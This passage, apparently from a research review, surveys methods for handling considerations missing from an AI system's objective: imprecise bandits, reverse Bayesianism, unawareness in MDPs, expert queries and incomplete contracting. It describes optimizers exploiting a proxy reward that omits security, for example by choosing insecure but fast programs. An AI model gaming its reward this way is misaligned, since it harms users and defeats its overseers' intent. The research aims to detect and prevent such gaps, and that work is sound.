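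Small tests like these can show that the update and the worst-case rule work as intended, and how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when the environment is safe. In both bandits, the true environment was among those the agent allowed for, so neither tests the case that motivates the theory, in which no complete hypothesis is right. They also don't involve multi-step planning, which Aryal and colleagues leave to future work.

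### Regret bounds and what they assume

The theory has gone further than the experiments. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. In every round, an adversary that has seen the whole history may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret over N rounds is here

N × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (lowest expected total reward of the algorithm),

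where the first term is what an agent that knew the sets could guarantee. Kosoy's algorithm has regret that grows roughly as √N, so four times as many rounds halve the average shortfall per round.

One of Kosoy's examples is a city whose residents make a steady number of leisure trips but switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. An agent that sets the traffic lights can learn the average total and treat the split as adversarial. The bound requires the following:

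- The reward is a known function of the action and the observed outcome, and it varies smoothly enough with the outcome.
- Each set consists of all distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. If hypotheses are instead inequalities about the average reward alone, the bounds are often poor.
- A limited number of parameters describes all the hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses is true.

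Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to a much wider class of problems, including robust Markov decision processes. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a bound of about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2).

The general learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The method sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This prevents any bettor from winning indefinitely, so the forecasts cannot stay inaccurate or overoptimistic for long.

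The environment has to satisfy at least one hypothesis, which is much easier when hypotheses can be partial. If it satisfies several, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest level guaranteed under any of them. However, the algorithms are not computationally efficient, and the general framework again assumes a known reward function.

### When the reward lacks a consideration

Kosoy's traffic example shows why that assumption matters. The general description of the problem counts both travel time and accidents, but the simplified version with formulas scores only the time drivers wait at red lights. If a road has a green light for g seconds and then a red light for r seconds, its drivers wait on average

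r²/(2(g + r)) seconds.

Halving both the green time g and the red time r halves the wait, so the score favors very short lights under every traffic pattern. If rapid switching causes accidents, planning for the worst traffic pattern will therefore not prevent them.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose a hypothesis allows z to take any value from 0 to 4 when x = 4. If the reward is 2x − 3z, the lower expectation is 8 − 12 = −4, and the agent avoids the option. If the reward is the learned proxy 0.5x, the lower expectation is 2, because the proxy does not depend on z. Knightian uncertainty about the environment protects against an unpredictable z only if the reward depends on z.

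Learning does not close this gap. As regret on the proxy shrinks, the agent gets better at finding options with a high x, including the one worth −4. The infra-Bayesian update has the same limitation because it calculates its offsets with the reward function the agent already has.

Aryal and colleagues note that robust Markov decision processes can represent uncertainty about the reward by using a set of reward functions. Like the earlier range of weights on z, this set covers only considerations that someone has thought of.

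In the robust decision processes that Appel and Kosoy study, the reward arrives with the next state, and both can come from an unknown set. An agent could then learn that an option is bad without knowing why, if the reward reflects the harm. A rater who sees the lost security would give such a reward, but a reward model whose only input is x would not. The regret bounds do not cover harm that the reward fails to reflect.

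A designer could also add an unobserved term to the reward and assume its worst value. A term with the same range for every option would leave the ranking unchanged, as would a fixed Wasserstein budget. The designer therefore needs some reason to expect larger hidden losses from some options than from others.

### Pessimism about human values

One proposal, from an online discussion of value learning, is that agents should be wary of large or unfamiliar changes. People have already shaped the world to suit themselves, so such changes are more likely to make things worse than better. Under this proposal, the agent would start with a prior that gives unfamiliar states a low average value and some chance of disaster. It would also rank options by their expected value minus L standard deviations, where L grows with the number of options. With millions of independent options, L would be about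 5, because the highest of so many estimates is probably a large overestimate.

In the running example, rejecting the bad option requires subtracting more than 50 standard deviations, so subtracting five would do little. The prior against unfamiliar states is more promising because nobody has to name z to use it. An option with x = 4 lies four standard deviations from the average option, so a strong enough prior would reject it. But the prior would not flag the option with x = 2 and z = 3, because its x is ordinary.

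A reply in the same discussion points out that corrections for overestimation matter only if they differ between options, and that the source of those differences is unclear. It also treats getting a neural network to reason this way as the harder problem. The proposal acknowledges that an agent with such priors might do nothing, or ask people to turn it off, until it had much more data.

### Diversity in place of anticipation

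In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning's formalism excludes the qualitatively unknown. It typically assumes that deployment will resemble training, and Bayesian methods require hypotheses to be defined in advance. Lehman and colleagues warn that optimizing hard within such a closed model can make a system more fragile. Their example is the 2007 mortgage crisis, in which lenders relied on models that assumed defaults could not become highly correlated.

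They contrast machine learning with evolution. In most machine learning, designers collect the problems they can anticipate, train one policy on them and deploy it. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and later conditions eliminate those that cannot cope. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and thrived in conditions very different from those they had evolved in.

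In the running example, a developer might try several optimizers with different designs on a small scale and keep those whose programs still work well after months of use. Attackers would break into programs with poor security, and the developer would drop the optimizers that wrote them, even if nobody had listed security as a consideration. This can expose a gap in the specification that no calculation within the original model would reveal.

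The filter has to select for what people care about, though. Evolution selects for persistence, and the same mussels displaced native species and clogged water intake pipes. Lehman and colleagues offer an untested research direction, with no guarantee that it will work. Filtering also reveals a missing consideration only after a system that lacks it has failed, so it is unsuitable for harms that would be unacceptable even once.

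## Finding and adding considerations nobody listed

To learn about a missing consideration before it causes a failure, a developer has to extend the list of things the objective can depend on. Economists have studied how beliefs should change when such a list grows, and computer scientists have built agents that add to their own lists. Both approaches still rely on someone who can recognize the missing item when it appears.

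### Why a fixed list of states rules out unawareness

In a standard model of uncertainty, each state gives an answer to every question the model covers. Someone who wonders whether a program is secure considers some states in which it is and others in which it isn't. The model has no way to describe someone who has never thought about security.

In 1998 the economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that standard state spaces rule out unawareness altogether, which is why Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from a more general model. The argument makes three assumptions about unaware people:

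- Someone unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of their own unawareness of it.

Suppose a person is unaware of a security breach, and let U be the event that they are unaware of it. They are then unaware of U too, so they do not know that they do not know U. But they can never know U, so "this person does not know U" is true in every state. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state, so this person does know that they do not know U. This is a contradiction, so a person in a standard model cannot be unaware of the breach.

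Assigning the breach a probability of zero does not represent unawareness of it either. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability would bet everything they own against it. Someone who has never thought of the event has no view on such a bet.

### Updating when the list grows

Karni and Vierø build the states from lists of actions and outcomes. A state assigns one outcome to each action, so two actions and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, and discovering a third action instead raises it to eight.

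They assume that people maximize expected utility before and after a discovery, and that the discovery doesn't change their preferences between options that differ only in the old states. They prove that the old states must then keep their relative probabilities:

π_new(s) / π_new(t) = π_old(s) / π_old(t), for any two old states s and t.

When new states appear, the probabilities of the old ones fall in proportion. Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism because in ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some states and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion.

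Suppose a developer is deciding whether to accept an optimizer's change to a program and then realizes that the change could let attackers take over the program.

| Outcome | Value | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs faster | 2 | 60% | 48% |
| Runs as before | 0 | 30% | 24% |
| Runs slower | −1 | 10% | 8% |
| Attackers take over | −10 | Not listed | 20% |

The probabilities of the old outcomes stay in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, while the expected value of the change falls from 1.1 to −1.12. The theorem doesn't determine the 20% probability of a takeover, but the decision depends on it, since the change is worth accepting if that probability is below about 9.9%. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't specify a starting prior either. That is a fair defense of the theory, but the developer still needs an estimate of the probability of a takeover.

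Discovering a feature such as z in the running example divides old states instead of adding new ones beside them. "An option with x = 4" becomes "x = 4 and z = 2", "x = 4 and z = 4" and so on. In Schipper's example of such a division, a person thinks p is twice as likely as not-p, then becomes aware of a further question q. One permitted update gives probability 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations, so the probability of p is still 2/3.

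In this way, the developer also keeps what they learned from 10,000 labels without z. An ordinary option is still worth 0.5x on average. Discovering z changes only the predictions for particular options, because the developer can now take their z into account.

### Objections to keeping the old ratios

A discovery may be evidence about the old outcomes and so change their relative probabilities. If the optimizer usually gains speed by skipping security checks, the 20% for a takeover should come entirely from "runs faster", which leaves 40%, 30% and 10% for the old outcomes. "Runs faster" was twice as likely as "runs as before" and is now only a third more likely. Philosophers have both defended and criticized reverse Bayesianism, and Schipper asks why anyone should keep ratios formed from a list that turned out to be defective.

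Schipper also shows that a slight doubt about the original beliefs can change the ratios. Suppose a person is 99% confident that p and not-p are equally likely, and gives 1% to the view that p is twice as likely as not-p. After the person becomes aware of q, the first view might divide into 100 equally probable versions, each with 0.99%, while the second stays undivided at 1%. A person who acts only on the most probable view will now treat p as twice as likely as not-p. This depends on ignoring all the other views, since a person who averages over them all gives p a probability of 50.2% both before and after.

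Some discoveries show that an old state was impossible. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives an even chance of competing next month. The athlete then learns that the drug is addictive, so taking it rules out competing next month and might end their career. Karni and colleagues' rule keeps the old probability ratios only among states that remain possible. Only one of the athlete's two original states remains possible, so there is no ratio to keep and the rule does not constrain the new probabilities.

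Reverse Bayesianism also requires that discoveries leave people's ranking of known outcomes unchanged. This is probably the most troublesome condition for specification gaps, because "runs faster" looks less attractive to someone who has just realized that making a program faster can make it less secure. The theory can treat "faster and secure" and "faster but insecure" as separate outcomes, but then the developer has to value both from scratch. Schipper reports that a 2017 experiment could not reject the condition, but its subjects discovered only extra outcomes in lotteries.

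### Expecting a discovery

In the original theory, people always believe that their current list is complete, however often it has grown. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, working paper 2014, published 2017) adds an outcome called "none of the above". A person gives it a probability, which can differ between actions, and a utility, which reflects whether they find the unknown frightening or exciting.

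Their example is a choice between an old medication and a newly approved one. To put numbers on it, suppose the old one succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time, and has a 10% chance of an effect nobody has thought of. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unknown effect u, the old medication is worth 0.6 on average and the new one 0.7 + 0.1u. A patient should prefer the new one if u is above −1.

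An observer can detect an unlisted concern from a person's choices. A patient might bet that a new medication is more likely to succeed than the old one, yet take the old one. These choices would be inconsistent if success and failure were the only outcomes the patient had in mind.

Karni and Vierø let an option deliver an unknown outcome only in states where one is discovered. Adding "none of the above" to a standard model would not achieve the same thing, because people would have to rank an option that delivers an unknown outcome for certain, even though nobody could deliver it if no discovery occurred. The model's set of states is also fixed, so it could not grow after a discovery.

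Suppose doctors now discover that the new medication can damage the liver. The ratio of success to failure stays at 7 to 2, but the model is compatible with several views about what else remains unknown.

| Outcome of the new medication | Before | After, equally wary of surprises | After, less wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70% | 63% | 70% |
| Failure | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Liver damage | Not listed | 9% | 6% |
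| None of the above | 10% | 10% | 4% |

A third patient might take the discovery as a sign of how little anyone knows and raise the last figure above 10%.

A developer can use the same idea to treat unusual options with more suspicion than ordinary ones. In the running example, the reward model without z predicts 2.0 for the optimizer's choice and 0.5 for an ordinary option with x = 1. Suppose an unlisted effect would be worth −20 and the ordinary option has a 1% chance of causing it. The optimizer's choice is then better only if its own chance is below 8.5%. The developer could estimate that chance from a record of past surprises. If 5 of the last 40 equally unusual proposals had unlisted effects, the estimate would be 12.5% and the developer should reject the optimizer's choice.

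Without such a record, any single figure is hard to justify. Another economist, Asen Kochov, uses a set of priors to represent the beliefs of people who know their picture is incomplete. The criteria for choosing with a set of probabilities then apply again.

### How long to keep searching

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows it may have overlooked some of its possible actions. They add an "explore" action to a Markov decision process, which may reveal a new action each time the agent uses it. Let D(t) be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts failed. The chance that T attempts all fail is

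(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(T)) ≤ exp(−(D(1) + … + D(T))).

The agent will eventually find the action if the sum of the D(t) grows without limit, but it may never find it if the sum stays finite and every D(t) is below 1. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, whether the sum grows without limit determines whether any algorithm can learn to act nearly as well as possible.

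| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Still undiscovered after 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.5% | 50.005% |

When possible actions are tested at random from a finite set, the chance of success stays constant from one test to the next. But in a search for a mathematical proof, each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists, so the chance of success falls.

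A developer could treat each outside review of a system as an attempt to find a missing consideration. If each review independently has a 1% chance of finding one that exists, 300 reviews have about a 95% chance of finding it. But if reviewers have similar backgrounds and mostly repeat one another, each further review may be less likely to find it, and thousands of extra reviews would add almost nothing. Adding reviewers with different training, or with access to different records, would then help far more than adding reviewers of the same kind.

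The theory has limits for this purpose because its agent knows the function D, which a developer has to guess. The agent can also try any action it finds and observe the true reward, whereas a reviewer who notices a side effect still has to work out how much it matters.

### Learning new variables from an expert

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, built an agent that starts without some of the variables and actions it needs and gets them from an expert. It can learn of them in three ways:

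- If the agent performs badly for long enough, the expert names a better action than the one it just took. This action may be new to the agent.
- If the expert recommends different actions in two situations that look the same to the agent, the agent asks what differs between them.
- If no function of the known variables fits the rewards so far, the agent asks which other variable affects the reward.

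The last of these queries addresses a specification gap directly. If two options with x = 4 earned rewards of 2 and −4, no function of x could fit both, so the agent would ask for z.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it keeps most of its earlier conclusions. For instance, it assigns some probability (10% in the experiments) to explanations that include the new variable and preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the old explanations, much as in reverse Bayesianism.

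Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard problems. In one, a robot has to fetch coffee and can carry an umbrella in case of rain. The problem has six variables and four actions, but the agent began with one of each. In the other, a factory has to shape, paint and join parts. That problem has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action, and the agent began with one variable and four actions. The agent learned near-optimal behavior in both and learned faster than a version that started again after each discovery.

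The expert's tolerance affected what the agent discovered. With a tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to the level the expert tolerates if every variable matters to the best policy. A consideration may stay missing if leaving it out adds less loss than that.

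These results assume an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. They therefore cover considerations missing from the system's list, but not ones nobody has thought of. In practice, the expert could be wrong or could miss the same consideration as the system, like the restaurant user who never saw the break-in.

The agent also assumes that rewards contain no noise, so it never has to tell noise from a missing consideration. With the raters from the running example, two labels for the same option nearly always differ. The agent would soon find that no function fits and ask for another variable, even if it already had every relevant variable. A version for noisy labels should ask only when labels vary more than repeated labels of the same option do.

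### Asking about features people may have overlooked

People who demonstrate a task may ignore a feature because they don't care about it or because they were concentrating on something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to separate these cases. Their robot assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + … + βₖθₖφₖ),

where φᵢ measures feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is near 0, the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about θᵢ.

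The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who control a feature carefully keep it fairly constant, so wide variation suggests that they did not attend to it. The robot judges whether the variation is wide by comparing it with the variation in simulated demonstrations, some where the feature mattered and some where it did not. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It gives more weight to what the new demonstrations show about that feature.

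In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. The table shows the average change in reward, as a fraction of the difference in reward between the best and worst test paths.

| What the robot did before asking for more demonstrations | Change in reward |
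|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |
| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The differences are statistically significant but small, and they depend on the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also lowered the reward, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations did direct participants' attention. Nearly all who received one reported emphasizing the feature it named, while those who watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem.

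The study does not test whether the robot can tell indifference from inattention, because the participants already knew that all four features mattered. Every explanation also named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters.

The method also needs a list that already contains the feature. In the simulations with irrelevant objects, the language model GPT-5.2 removed features it judged unnecessary and was told to remove any whose relevance was unclear. This saves people from pointless questions, but a developer who is worried about missing considerations should keep the doubtful features. The robot would probably also fail to ask about a feature that happened to stay constant in every demonstration, because it would look like one that people had controlled carefully.

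### Stress-testing a specification

A developer can search for missing features by comparing cases that a specification treats alike, whether the specification is a score or a written document:

1. Collect complete cases from different sources, such as programs by ordinary engineers and programs by the optimizer, and match them on everything the specification mentions.
2. Ask people who can inspect everything to judge the cases in each pair, without telling them where the cases came from.
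3. If they consistently prefer one source, ask for their reasons and turn the most common reason into a feature that someone can record.
4. Record the feature on fresh cases and check whether it explains the judgments.

In the running example, an ordinary program with x = 2 is worth about 1, while one with x = 2 and z = 3 is worth −5. With ten such pairs, the estimate of this difference of 6 would have a standard error of about 0.45. The cases have to come from different sources because ten pairs of ordinary programs would show no consistent difference. For a written document, cases in which two of its principles conflict also help, since people may settle the conflict by appealing to something the document omits.

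Language models can easily generate cases and suggest reasons. But a model trained on the same feedback as the reward model may miss the same considerations, so people should judge at least some of the cases themselves.

The last step guards against plausible but mistaken explanations. If the reviewers mention security and the developer records z for 100 options, the estimated weight on z will be about −3, with a standard error of 0.4. The leftover variance will fall from 1.00 to about 0.64, which matches the raters' noise and suggests that nothing else important is missing on ordinary options. If the developer records an irrelevant feature instead, such as variable-name length, the leftover variance will stay near 1.00.

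### What adding the feature achieves

Once the developer records z, the model can represent the true value, 2x − 3z. The table shows the model's expected prediction for the optimizer's choice, which has x = 4 and z = 4 and a true value of −4.

| Labels | Prediction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 without z | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 100 with z | −4 | 0.86 |
| 100 with z, plus the 10,000 without it | −4 | 0.80 |
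| 400 with z | −4 | 0.43 |
| 100 with z, on options where z varies independently of x | −4 | 0.45 |

The specification gap has become ordinary statistical uncertainty. The standard error has risen from 0.04 to 0.86, but it now describes the error the model is likely to make, and more labels reduce it.

The old labels help very little here because they accurately estimate the value of options whose z is typical for their x, but not the separate effect of z. Labeling new options chosen so that z varies independently of x (in the table, with a standard deviation of 1) helps much more. 100 of these labels are as informative about this option as roughly 360 ordinary ones.

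### Incomplete contracts and longer specifications

Each discovery makes the specification longer, with no obvious point at which it would be complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this problem with contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall short because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have similar limits, which makes misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

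Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase, because they know that the contract has implied terms and that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will similarly need to draw on norms and institutions outside the reward.

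They consider writing those norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they do not propose it. The right action depends on the setting, and a system would need to work out what the people around it would accept. If the boxes hold medical equipment for an emergency, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, but the patients may care a great deal if they regard it as sacred.

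Adding considerations to a list can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary even though it can measure test scores. Rewarding test scores would draw teachers' effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, if a developer adds memory use to a score that already rewards speed but still omits security, the optimizer has another way to raise its score at the expense of security. It may be better to weaken the rewards for what is easy to measure until the developer can measure the rest.

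Still, explicit lists have advantages over norms. Once security is on the list, the developer can record it, estimate its weight and test whether the system respects it. Testing whether a system has correctly inferred an unwritten norm is much harder. Communities also disagree about norms, and there may be none yet for things that only AI systems can do. A system that knows a norm also needs a reason to follow it. The human worker has a job and a reputation to lose, but the robot has no reason to avoid the vase unless its objective gives weight to what people would accept.

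Relying on norms is more practical now than it was in 2018, because language models can often describe what people would expect in a situation no specification mentions. Merker and colleagues used one to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary. Developers can reasonably list and measure the considerations they have already found to matter, and have the system apply common norms, or ask, where the list gives no answer.

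Contracts also rely on people outside the agreement to settle what it implied. Courts do this, but only after someone brings a complaint. In the restaurant example, that would be the customer who lost the reservation, so developers need to give people like that customer a way to contact them.
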